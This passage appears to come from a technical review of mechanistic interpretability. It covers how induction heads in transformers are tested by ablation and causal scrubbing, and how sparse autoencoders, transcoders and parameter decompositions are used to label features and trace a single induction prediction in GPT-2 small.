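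Even a full ablation can understate a head's importance if other heads do the same job or later layers make up for the loss. Conversely, general damage to the model is not evidence that a head has a specific function. Ablating the same number of other heads in the same layers is a useful control for this.

Another control is a measure that shouldn't depend on induction. Saldaña Ulloa ablated the induction circuit in Pythia models and found that a gap related to the written form of words barely changed, at 1.009 times its original size. He also tried to compare damage to two abilities with a single index, but this failed. A few ablations did far more damage than the rest, so after he rescaled the two measures, the index reflected little more than the larger one. Reporting the change in each measure separately avoids this problem.

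### The evidence from training

Olsson and colleagues first made the case that induction heads matter beyond literal copying, in a study of 34 transformers that included more than 50,000 ablations of individual heads. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Most of this ability appeared suddenly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, when the difference in loss rose from less than 0.15 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms) to about 0.4. When the loss is 0.4 nats lower, the probability of the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as high.

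Induction heads formed in the same period, which Olsson and colleagues call a phase change. It shows up as a small bump in the overall training curve. The one-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and gained little in-context learning. No change in the training settings at that point could explain the timing. The phase change also appeared when some of the small models were trained only on books.

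Timing alone can't establish the cause, for two reasons that Olsson and colleagues discuss. The phase change could be when models learn to combine heads in different layers, which would make induction heads and other useful circuits possible at once. The larger models also had only 14 or 15 saved versions from all of training, so changes that happened at different times could look simultaneous.

They then made a change that should affect induction directly. In a "smeared key" model, each head can mix every position's key with the key from the position before:

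new key_j = σ(α) key_j + (1 − σ(α)) key_{j−1}

Here α is a number that each head learns, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. As predicted, one-layer models with this built-in shift developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than they did without the shift. This suggests that the ability to match preceding tokens is enough to produce the jump. It is weaker evidence about large models, which could contain many other mechanisms.

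The ablations are the strongest evidence. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads, from the start of the phase change until the end of training. Removing an induction head also partly reversed the phase change's effect on the model's predictions. Removing most other heads increased the measured amount of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this is because context helps more when the model has become worse at predicting a token in other ways.

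The ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLP layers. In an attention-only model, in-context learning is essentially a sum of contributions from different heads. With MLP layers, it can also come from interactions between MLPs and heads, and the damage from removing a head then no longer corresponds neatly to that head's share. Olsson and colleagues didn't ablate heads in their large models because of the computing cost. They rate their own evidence as follows:

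| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They provide most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

### How much the simple circuit explains

A head can matter without working as the simple account of the circuit says. In another comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described how his group tested that account in two-layer attention-only models. They replaced the heads' attention with idealised versions and measured how much of each head's benefit remained. Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token kept 99% of its benefit. Making the induction head attend only to exact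 matches, or to the first token, kept about 65%. Adding matches on the last two tokens recovered another 10%.

Causal scrubbing, a form of resample ablation, is a stricter test that covers the whole explanation. The analyst writes down which inputs each part of the circuit is supposed to use, then replaces every other input with activations from an unrelated text. If the explanation is complete, the loss should stay the same.

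Researchers applied this method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, using texts ending in tokens that induction tends to help predict. The model's loss was 0.160, and resampling the outputs of its two induction heads raised it to 0.213. An explanation would recover 100% of the heads' benefit if it brought the loss back to 0.160, and none if it left the loss at 0.213.

The simple account says that the induction heads' queries and values come straight from the token embeddings, while their keys come from one previous-token head. It recovered only 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The researchers then added to it in stages:

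| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also includes the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns from an unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys can also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Three first-layer heads act as if they always attended to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
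| Allows for some exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The simple account is least accurate for the queries. The first-layer heads change the representation of the current token before the induction heads use it, so the raw embedding is a poor substitute for that representation. Three of these first-layer heads mostly attend to copies of the current token. At "Democratic", one of them attends to every earlier "Democratic". Every copy of a token has the same embedding in the first layer, so attending to a distant copy produces the same output as attending to the current position. Treating the heads as if they always attended to the current token therefore works better than using the attention pattern from an unrelated text, which destroys this behaviour.

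The previous-token head has exceptions too. In one text, the apostrophe in "I've" took up two tokens, and at "ve" the head skipped both and attended to "I". When the previous token was "a", the head attended to the token two places back. An explanation that kept the real attention patterns of all the relevant first-layer heads recovered 91%, but it is less informative about what those heads do than the version that recovered 89%.

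The test therefore supports the basic circuit, but the circuit accounts for only part of the calculation, even in a two-layer model with no MLPs. An analyst who uses raw embeddings to calculate a match in GPT-2 small will probably miss part of the score too.

### Signs of induction in larger models

Larger models show the same behaviour on random tokens, although the details of the circuit are less clear. In *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, Luick (2024) studied GPT-2 XL, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Luick gave each model a sequence of 64 random tokens twice, slightly shrank the vector at one position before the first layer, and measured how far the vectors at later positions moved. If the model performs induction, changing a token B in the first copy should have a large effect at the preceding token A in the second copy, 63 positions later, because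 the model has to predict B there.

In the early layers, the largest effect near the repeat was generally 64 positions later, at the second copy of the same token. In later layers, it moved to 63 positions later, just before that copy. The shift happened at roughly layers 15 to 20 of Gemma's 26, and more gradually between about layers 15 and 30 of GPT-2 XL's 48. The GPT-2 XL head that Lieberum found, L21H20, is within that range. In Llama, the location of the largest effect moved back and forth several times in the early layers before settling.

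In Gemma, attention and MLP layers contributed almost equally to the total effect at 63 positions. The MLP layers can only have strengthened or transformed what attention had already brought to those positions. A list of induction heads therefore may not fully explain how a large model copies. Luick's method doesn't identify individual heads, and he tested it only on random tokens.

Mistry and colleagues tested the causal role of induction heads in models the size of GPT-2 small. They gave each model 500 common tokens in random order, then repeated the middle token. About 1,000 steps into training, the probability of the token that had followed the middle one in the list rose roughly tenfold. After training, they removed the heads with the highest induction scores, about 5% of all heads, and this preference for continuing the list disappeared. Removing the same number of other heads from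 the same layers had a much smaller effect, especially in the models trained on larger datasets. These results are good evidence that copying a list in order depends on a few induction heads, but they don't cover other tasks that require a model to learn from its context.

### How much in-context learning these heads explain

Researchers disagree about in-context learning partly because they measure it in different ways. Olsson and colleagues measure how much a model's predictions improve as a text gets longer. Many other researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several examples of a task and the model has to complete a new example.

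The two measures change very differently as models grow. Olsson and colleagues found that their score stayed close to 0.4 nats from a two-layer model to one with 13 billion parameters, and changing which tokens they compared made little difference. The larger models predicted better throughout the text, but they gained most of their advantage in the first ten tokens. Few-shot performance generally improves a great deal with size. A score that hardly changes with size can't explain that improvement, so showing that induction heads produce the score wouldn't show what produces few-shot learning.

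Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt tested whether few-shot learning in 12 language models depends more on induction heads or on function-vector heads. The outputs of function-vector heads represent the task that the examples illustrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. Few-shot performance depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change during training.

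This finding is compatible with much of the earlier evidence. Induction heads could cause the jump in in-context learning early in training, and other mechanisms could replace them later. Olsson and colleagues say their case is stronger for the phase change than for the end of training, because the mechanism could change while the score stays the same. They also suggest that larger models may form other useful combinations of heads during the phase change.

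The answer also depends on what counts as induction. Olsson and colleagues include looser matching, and cite the translation head as evidence that the same heads can do more than copy tokens. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues distinguish token induction heads from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of whole words. In their experiments, concept heads were responsible for word-by-word translation, while copying nonsense text depended on token heads. When they ablated the token heads, models often paraphrased passages instead of copying them word for word.

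If concept heads count as induction heads, induction explains much more of what models do with their context than under the strict definition. But scoring heads on random tokens is then a poor way to find the relevant ones, because random tokens have no shared meaning to match. The translation head in the 13-billion-parameter model did well on both kinds of text, so the two groups may overlap.

For large models, the evidence best supports the limited claim that induction heads are important for copying text exactly and may help other mechanisms form during training. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations are direct evidence against the claim that induction heads account for most few-shot learning, whereas the original evidence from large models was only correlational.

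### Why random tokens don't settle what a head does

Random tokens rule out other explanations for copying, but they also leave out most of what a head encounters in normal use. HeadVis, the tool that Luger and colleagues built for examining attention heads, therefore calculates an induction score on ordinary text. This score uses the same idea as the prefix-matching score, averaging a head's attention wherever a token has occurred before. In Claude Haiku 3.5, high-scoring heads in the early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely.

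Even on ordinary text, this score counts only exact matches between tokens. It misses the looser matches that Luger and colleagues found heads making between words in different languages, opposites, "aunt" and "uncle", and the first items of two lists. For the head that matches line endings by sound, they split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features. The strongest pair linked a line-ending "-ea" sound at the current token with a line break that followed an "ee" sound. The OV side was the same as in literal induction, so only the matching was looser.

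A head that gives a clear result on artificial text may also do other things. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, one head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other cities. But on ordinary text, many of the head's strongest examples didn't fit this pattern, and some had nothing to do with places. Likewise, a head with an induction score of 0.98 on random tokens may also have other roles on ordinary text.

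Luger and colleagues also examined a head already known for picking the right answer to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated it most contained such a question. The head seemed to copy whatever content the model had marked as relevant, in tasks such as labelling the sentiment of a text or following a dialogue between two speakers. The researchers think this may be one general behaviour, but they had looked at only a few examples and couldn't describe it precisely enough to test.

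To interpret a high-scoring head, an analyst should therefore also look at the ordinary texts where it is most active and measure the effect of ablating it there. Sometimes this isn't enough, because the words don't show what information the head is using. In a text about Zambia, the head from the city experiment attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. They could explain this only by examining the features active at each position.

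## Finding and labelling individual features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features by learning to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The analyst records the activations at one place in the model over many texts, then trains the SAE on them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, give the standard equations for an activation vector a:

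f = ReLU(W_enc (a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = b_dec + Σ_i f_i d_i

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature's activation f_i is zero or positive. The vector d_i is feature i's decoder direction, row i of W_enc is its encoder direction, and the b terms are learned offsets. Training minimises this loss over all the recorded activations:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes most activations to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Every decoder direction has length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations, without making them sparser.

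Suppose a is (3, 4), there are no offsets, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two rebuild a with activations of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. The third alone rebuilds it with an activation of 5, for a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours a separate direction for any combination that occurs often. The penalty also makes activations too small. With the third direction, for example, the loss is lowest at an activation of 5 − λ/2 instead of 5. Newer designs reduce this problem. Top-k SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations, while gated SAEs calculate separately which features are active and how strongly.

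A transcoder has almost the same equations, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input x:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = b_dec + Σ_i f_i d_i

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

### Choosing where to train

The choice of activations determines what an analyst can conclude from the features:

| Where | What the features reveal | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | What information is present at a position | Which layer wrote it |
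| Attention output before W_O | What the layer moved, and from which heads and positions | Why the heads attended there |
| Attention output after W_O | What the layer wrote to the stream | Which head wrote each part, and why it attended there |
| MLP input to output (transcoder) | What in the input activates a feature, and what the feature writes | Whether the MLP does the calculation in the same way |

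Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used the second option in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, the founding study of attention outputs. They concatenated the 64 numbers that each of the 12 heads produces before W_O, which gives 768 numbers per layer in GPT-2 small. They expected to find the same features on either side of W_O because it is linear, but before W_O each decoder direction divides into 12 slices, one per head. They trained one SAE for the whole layer because several heads may produce a feature together.

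For MLP layers, an SAE on the output identifies what the layer wrote, but tracing a feature back to the input means going through 3,072 nonlinear neurons. A transcoder feature's activation depends on a single dot product with the input, so an analyst can calculate how much each earlier component contributed to it. But a transcoder is a different function from the MLP and can compute similar outputs in a different way.

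### Measuring the quality of a dictionary

Analysts commonly report three numbers. L0 is the average number of features active per token. Variance explained compares the reconstruction with simply guessing the average activation ā every time:

variance explained = 1 − Σ ‖a − â‖² / Σ ‖a − ā‖²

An SAE can score well on variance explained and still lose a small part of the activation that matters a great deal to the model. Loss recovered tests for this. The analyst substitutes the reconstruction for the real activation, lets the rest of the model run, and compares the damage with that of zero ablation:

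loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

For example, suppose the normal loss is 3.30. Replacing an attention layer's output with zeros raises it to 3.50, and replacing it with an SAE's reconstruction raises it to 3.34, so the SAE recovers 80%. Now suppose zeroing the residual stream raises the loss to 10.80 and a residual stream SAE raises it to 3.60. That SAE recovers 96%, even though it increases the loss by more than seven times as much as the attention SAE. Kissane and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the raw losses too. They also note that zero ablation may be too harsh a baseline.

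Their SAEs for GPT-2 small had 24,576 features per layer, or 49,152 in layers 5 and 7. They trained them on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. Two of the researchers then examined 30 random features from each layer, leaving out "dead" features that almost never activate, and counted those with a clear explanation. Some of the results were:

| Layer of GPT-2 small | L0 | Loss recovered | Features with a clear explanation |
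|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% |
| 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% |
| 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% |
| 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% |
| 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% |
| 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% |

The average over all 12 layers was 80%. The figures for individual layers are uncertain because each is based on only 30 features. For layer 8, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41% to 77%. An SAE for layer 6 of Google's Gemma-2B had 90 active features per token and recovered 75% of the loss.

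### Labelling a feature

Training gives the features numbers but no names. To label one, an analyst can combine four kinds of evidence:

1. Top-activating texts. Read the 20 or so texts where the feature is most active, and some where it is weakly active. A label that fits only the top examples may miss most of what the feature responds to.
2. Controlled prompts. Write texts that differ in one respect and check whether the activation changes as the label predicts.
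3. Logit weights. For an attention feature, calculate W_U W_O d_i, which lists the tokens whose logits the feature directly raises or lowers.
4. Direct feature attribution. Split the feature's activation by head and by source position, to find out where the information came from.

Direct feature attribution works because, before the ReLU, a feature's activation is a linear function of the heads' outputs. With the attention weights frozen and the offsets left out, it is

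f_i (before ReLU) = Σ_h Σ_j a_j^h (w_i^h · v_j^h)

Here w_i^h is head h's slice of the encoder direction, v_j^h is the head's value vector at position j, and a_j^h is its attention weight on that position. If a head gives "board" an attention weight of 0.8 and the dot product of w_i^h and v_j^h is 6.5, that position contributes 5.2. If all other contributions total 0.3, about 95% of the activation came from that head attending to "board". The calculation takes the attention weights as given, so it can't show why the head attended to "board".

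Kissane and colleagues also introduced weight-based head attribution, which needs no text. It measures how much of a feature's decoder direction belongs to each head:

share of head h = ‖d_i^h‖ / Σ_k ‖d_i^k‖

In GPT-2 small, if a feature were spread evenly over the 12 heads, each head's share would be about 8%. The share is only a rough guide to what a head does on a particular text, but researchers can use it to sort thousands of features by head quickly.

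### An induction feature for "board"

Kissane and colleagues' most detailed example is a feature from the last layer of GELU-2L, a two-layer model used for experiments. The feature is active on the second A in texts of the form "A board … A", such as a later "black" in a text that contains "blackboard". They labelled the feature "'board' comes next by induction" and tested that label.

They wrote a simple rule to detect this pattern and compared it with the feature's activations. High activations matched the rule closely. Weak activations included many false positives, some of which were looser cases of "board" induction that the rule missed. In a million tokens, they also found 68 places where the pattern was present but the feature was inactive. "Board" was clearly a poor prediction in these places, often because the text contained a stronger case of induction for another token.

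Two other labels could fit the same top-activating texts, but tests ruled both out. The feature does not respond to induction in general, because on repeated random tokens it was active only where "board" came next. It also does not respond whenever the model expects "board". It was inactive after a sentence about fingernails on a "chalk", where "board" is the obvious continuation, but became active when the researchers added "chalkboard" earlier in the text.

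The feature's causes and effects are consistent with its label. "Board" has the feature's highest logit weight. When the researchers ablated the feature over 10 million tokens, 82% of the total increase in loss occurred where "board" was the correct next token. L1H6, a known induction head, accounted for 94% of the variance in the feature's activation. Most of the information came from earlier "board" tokens, which accounted for over 99.9% of the variance once weak activations were excluded.

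A search for similar features found 586 with at least 60% of their weight in L1H6, about 5% of the SAE's live features. For each, Kissane and colleagues took the token with the highest logit weight and checked whether the feature stayed off before a pair first appeared and came on when it repeated. By this test, 450 of the 586 behaved like induction features, compared with 3 of 500 features that had little weight in L1H6. Induction therefore takes up hundreds of features in this SAE, roughly one for each token the head can copy. The SAE can't have a feature for every token in the vocabulary, because it has only 16,384 features and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens.

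### What the features reveal about GPT-2 small's heads

Kissane and colleagues found induction features, local context features and high-level context features in all three models they studied. Local context features are active for a short stretch of text. One is active in questions beginning with "Which" and raises the logit of the question mark. High-level context features stay active through most of a text on one subject, such as pets. GPT-2 small also had features for repeated tokens, the next item in a sequence, names from earlier in the text, and tokens to avoid repeating. One feature in layer 9 predicts "half" in phrases such as "two and a half". This surprised the researchers, because detecting a combination of words seems better suited to an MLP layer.

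The researchers then examined the ten features with the largest share in each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. The features in layers 0 to 3 mostly concerned single tokens and word pairs. Those in layers 4 to 9 were more abstract, and grammar became prominent again in the last layer. In only 14 heads were all ten features closely related, so the researchers estimated that about 90% of heads have at least two unrelated roles. In another eight heads, all but one or two features were closely related. Counting those heads as having a single role would lower the estimate to about 85%.

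They checked one case without SAEs. The features of L10H2 suggested that it both copies digits and completes shortened web links. On separate datasets for these two tasks, ablating L10H2 damaged predictions more than ablating any other head in layer 10. However, the survey misses anything that several heads do together, because they chose the features with the largest share in one head.

### Long-prefix and short-prefix induction

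The same survey helped explain why GPT-2 small has more than one induction head in layer 5. The top features of L5H1 were active where at least two tokens matched earlier text, as in "A B C … A B", where the predicted next token is C. L5H5 mostly performed induction when one token matched. Kissane and colleagues call these long-prefix and short-prefix induction, respectively.

They tested the difference on repeated stretches of various lengths, made of random tokens. With a one-token match, L5H1 gave less than 0.3 of its attention to the token that induction predicts. With longer matches, it gave more than 0.7. L5H5 gave about 0.7 even with a one-token match. The usual search for induction heads can't separate the two heads because it uses a repeated block of 50 random tokens, where every position after the first has a match of at least two tokens.

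They also took real texts with a two-token match and replaced the earlier A with a random token, so that only B still matched. L5H1's average attention to C fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's was still 0.43. L5H1's direct contribution to the correct logit also rose sharply with longer matches, while L5H5's stayed fairly constant. On ordinary text, L5H1 attended mostly to tokens after long matches and L5H5 to tokens after short ones.

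L5H1 therefore behaves much like D'Angelo and colleagues' constructed circuit when that circuit counts only full matches. The evidence for these two heads is strong because the tests didn't rely on the SAEs that suggested the idea, but it doesn't establish that other models divide the work in the same way. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had earlier found long-prefix induction in both induction heads of a two-layer model.

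Features also helped identify what GPT-2 small's induction heads do in Wang and colleagues' sentences about "Mary and John", where the model should predict the name that isn't repeated. Wang and colleagues had found that these heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but they didn't know what it represented. Kissane and colleagues ablated the layer-5 features at the second "John" one at a time. The three that mattered most all depended on whether the earlier copy of the name came before or after "and".

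To test this, they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at that position with outputs from other sentences. Outputs from sentences with different names and extra filler preserved 93% of the model's preference for the correct name when the repeated name was on the same side of "and". Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%, and five other substitutes preserved between 29% and 68%. When the repeated name came just before "and", ordinary induction could supply this signal, because induction heads would attend to the "and" that follows it. Ge and colleagues, working at the same time, also found features related to "and".

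### Where dictionaries go wrong

An SAE can score well on average and still fail on the task under study. The SAE for layer 0 of GPT-2 small recovers 99% of the loss on ordinary text, but substituting its reconstruction noticeably weakened the model's preference for the correct name in these sentences. SAEs for layers 1 to 6 left the preference about the same. Those for layers 9 onward increased it, but this did not indicate accurate reconstruction, because the model's predictions as a whole had moved well away from the original. An analyst should therefore test reconstruction on the prompts of interest, using more than one measure.

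Dictionary size causes other errors. When the dictionary is too small, features that don't fit in it can appear as mixtures of the ones that do, which may explain some of the weak, unrelated activations of the "board" feature. When the dictionary is larger, training can split one concept into several narrow features, as with the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the earlier example. Makelov and colleagues found an extreme case in the queries of L10H0, a head that helps choose the name. Their SAEs often used ten or more features to represent whether the repeated name comes first or second, even though there are only two possibilities. Each feature was active on a small set of sentences with nothing obvious in common. Different random starts and training data produced similar features more often than chance, so simple overfitting doesn't explain the split.

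The same queries revealed another problem, which Makelov and colleagues call occlusion. The queries contain information about both names, and removing the information about either one changes the model's output by a similar amount. Yet the best SAEs had recognisable features for 85% of the non-repeated names, and no SAE had them for more than 10% of the repeated ones. The vectors for the non-repeated names are slightly longer, and when the researchers shortened them, the SAEs found more features for the repeated names. So when an SAE has no feature for something, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

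Barez and colleagues add that the results depend on training settings, and that the data may not determine a unique set of features. A lower training loss doesn't necessarily mean a better set. In a toy problem with two true features, Makelov and colleagues found that an SAE with many random directions could achieve a lower loss than an SAE with only the two correct directions.

An accurate label can also leave a feature's role unclear. Makelov and colleagues score labels by precision, the share of a feature's active examples that fit the label, and recall, the share of fitting examples where the feature is active. The F1 score combines them:

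F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A feature with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.02 scores only about 0.04. Even a score of 1 describes only when the feature is active, not how strongly it activates or whether later layers use it.

### Comparing SAEs with supervised dictionaries

Makelov and colleagues wanted a standard against which to judge SAEs, so they built dictionaries from facts they already knew about the sentences. They described each activation in GPT-2 small's name circuit as an average plus one vector for the non-repeated name, one for the repeated name and one for their order:

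a ≈ ā + u_name + u_repeated + u_order

To get the vector for "John" as the non-repeated name, they averaged the activations over all sentences where John has that role and subtracted the overall average. They then tested whether these vectors could perform the circuit's function and whether swapping one for another changed the model's prediction correctly. For example, subtracting the John vector and adding the Mary vector should have the same effect as using the activation from a sentence that contains Mary.

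Standard SAEs trained only on these sentences reconstructed the activations well enough for the model to do the task, but SAEs trained on OpenWebText did not. This seems to conflict with Kissane and colleagues' results for layers 1 to 6, but Makelov and colleagues studied the activations of particular heads, while Kissane and colleagues trained on whole attention layers.

Editing was harder for the SAEs, which could remove one feature and add one, roughly the same freedom as the supervised edits had. Standard SAEs did markedly worse than the supervised dictionaries, and those trained on OpenWebText did worse still. Gated and especially top-k SAEs trained on the task came close to the supervised dictionaries, particularly when an algorithm could choose any active features instead of the ones with the best labels. As a control, SAEs with random, frozen decoder directions did much worse than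 trained ones, so the learned features contain useful information.

A second experiment involved induction directly, using a small model trained on children's stories. In each text, a child loves one kind of animal and one sport, and the text continues "really loved both", after which the model can copy either word. When researchers edited the supervised animal feature, the new animal scored highest among the animals in 73% of cases, close to the 77% they got by substituting the real activation. Top-k SAEs trained on ordinary stories didn't match the full effect, even when the researchers changed eight features.

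These tests use highly regular sentences and depend on someone identifying the relevant facts beforehand. They still suggest that an SAE trained on general text may have well-labelled features that don't give precise control over a particular calculation.

### Decomposing attention itself

An attention-output feature describes what arrives at a position, so an analyst has to work out separately where it came from. In a 2025 update, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to learn both together. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained multitoken transcoders, which calculate a feature's activation at each source position and then move it using a learned combination of the model's own attention patterns:

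activation at position t = Σ_j (Σ_h ℓ_i^h a_tj^h) s_ij

Here s_ij is feature i's activation at source position j, a_tj^h is head h's attention from t to j, and ℓ_i^h, the head loading, sets how much feature i uses head h. A decoder then writes the result at position t.

In an 18-layer model, some of these transcoders' features clearly performed induction, mainly through heads already known for it. Many induction features had nearly identical head loadings, so they shared an attention pattern and differed in the information they moved. This is consistent with the family of single-token features in GELU-2L.

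Other results suggest that heads are often too small a unit. When the team restricted each feature to one head, the transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. This is a reason to be cautious about designs that give every head its own encoder, such as the attention transcoder in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), which studies a model that matches images with text. Features may also span layers. The team trained one SAE jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which had the clearest induction heads. It needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error.

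None of this explains why heads attend where they do. To study that, Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from matched pairs of query and key features. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, regardless of how many features the team allowed. Some matched surnames, and others words for directions or syllables beginning with C or K. But the reconstructions were poor unless many features were used at once, so the remaining attention could depend on something this method can't represent. The team describes all these results as preliminary.

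Parameter decomposition starts from the model's weights instead of its activations. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix of a four-layer language model into simple pieces:

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece U_c V_cᵀ is a matrix that reads one direction and writes one direction, and Δ is a small remainder. A second network, trained alongside, estimates how important each piece is at every token. Training requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when any combination of unimportant pieces is partly or fully removed, including combinations chosen to change the output most. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and about 205 of them mattered at a typical token. Allowing up to four times as many pieces didn't increase the number in use, whereas larger transcoders on the same model kept splitting their features.

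Their clearest result for induction concerns its first step. One head in layer 1 gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so the usual tests would label it the previous-token head. But this behaviour came mainly from one query piece and one key piece that were spread across several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect. The "previous-token head" in the simple account of induction may therefore be the most visible part of a calculation that several heads share.

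Braun and colleagues also found an example of a label that describes when a piece activates but not how it affects the output. One query piece activated strongly on most forms of "is" and similar verbs, but it usually affected the output only when a word such as "it" or "there" came before the verb, because only then did it match an active key piece.

Small explanations can mislead in a similar way. For "The princess lost", six pieces were enough to raise the probability of "her" from 0.59 to 0.90. When the researchers switched on the most damaging combination of the other pieces, that probability fell below 0.0005. A more robust explanation needed 150 pieces. Longer searches for damaging combinations eventually broke even the full decomposition.

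For induction as a whole, Braun and colleagues cite *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), which identified induction heads in a toy model. The model was a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, trained on a task that requires the standard two-step circuit. The paper also decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences about athletes and their sports, but warns that with so little data, unused pieces can take on calculations that the original model doesn't perform. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) trained its parameter decomposition of GPT-2 small on two billion tokens, with an average of 32 active pieces.

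## Tracing one induction prediction in GPT-2 small, feature by feature

A labelled feature explains little about a prediction until an analyst knows what activated it. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, examined this in one case of induction in GPT-2 small. Their text was "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." The tokenizer splits "WebM" into "Web" and "M", so at the second "Web" induction predicts "M". A feature active there raises the logits of single capital letters, including "M". Ge and colleagues traced its activation first to the earlier features that supplied the information about "M", then to the features that made an attention head read from the right position.

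### A graph with linear connections

Ge and colleagues ran the text through the model after replacing every MLP layer with a transcoder. They also trained SAEs on the token embeddings and on the output of every attention layer. The residual stream at any position is then a sum over all the features active in earlier layers:

x = Σ_v f_v d_v + position vector + reconstruction errors

Here f_v is feature v's activation and d_v is its decoder direction. Each feature's name shows which dictionary it comes from. For example, L0M.88 comes from the layer-0 transcoder (M for MLP), and L2A.14876 comes from the SAE on layer 2's attention output.

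Now take a later feature u with encoder direction w_u. Its activation, before the ReLU, is a dot product with w_u, so every earlier feature makes a separate contribution to it. If u belongs to a transcoder, a feature v at the same position contributes

f_v (w_u · d_v)

If u belongs to an attention-output SAE, information can also come from other positions. A feature v at position j contributes the following amount to u at position i:

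f_v Σ_h a_ij^h (w_u · W_OV^h d_v)

The sum runs over the heads in the layer, and a_ij^h is the attention weight that head h gave to position j on this text. The analyst keeps these weights fixed, along with the scale factors from layer normalisation. Suppose an "M" feature has an activation of 3, a single head gives the feature's position a weight of 0.8, and w_u · W_OV d_v is 2. The "M" feature then contributes 3 × 0.8 × 2 = 4.8.

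A path through an MLP layer's own neurons depends on which neurons are active, but with a transcoder, the connection between two features, w_u · d_v, is the same on every text. Ge and colleagues call this edge invariance. If one feature strongly activates another in one text, it will probably do so in the next, unless other features suppress the second one. Connections through attention are less stable because they also depend on where the heads attend.

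Each feature still contains a ReLU, which passes on its input unchanged if the feature is active and outputs zero if it is not. For a single text, the set of active features is fixed, so the whole calculation is a graph in which each node is an active feature and each connection multiplies by a fixed number. The graph's leaves, which are the nodes with no inputs, are the embedding features, the position vectors and the reconstruction errors.

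### Where the information about "M" came from

The largest contribution to the induction feature, 35.0% of its activation, came from L0M.88, a feature active at the first "M". Seven other features at the same position supplied another 33.0%. These seven came from the layer-0 attention output and the transcoders in layers 1 and 3, and represented either the token "M" or single capital letters in general. Most of the contributions from this position passed through one head, L5H1.

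That leaves 32% for everything else. These percentages are shares of a net total, and some features lower that total. In another example from the same paper, the text is "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", and a layer-1 feature is active inside square brackets. Its main source is an opening-bracket feature from the layer-0 transcoder. The opening-bracket feature supplied 104% of the activation at the "1"s and 103% at the "2". At the "3", just after the inner bracket closes, it supplied 314%, because a closing-bracket feature was cancelling most of its effect. A list of only the positive contributors would poorly explain the activation at the "3".

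Kissane and colleagues identified L5H1 as GPT-2 small's long-prefix induction head, which attends strongly only when at least two tokens match. The WebM text meets this condition, since "in" comes before "Web" both times. Two groups using different dictionaries therefore found the same head active under the expected conditions.

### Why the head attended to the first "M"

So far the trace takes L5H1's attention to the first "M" as given. To explain it, Ge and colleagues split the attention score. Because the query and the key are each built from a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

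score_ij = (1/8) Σ_p Σ_q f_p(i) f_q(j) (d_pᵀ W_QK d_q) + terms for positions, offsets and errors

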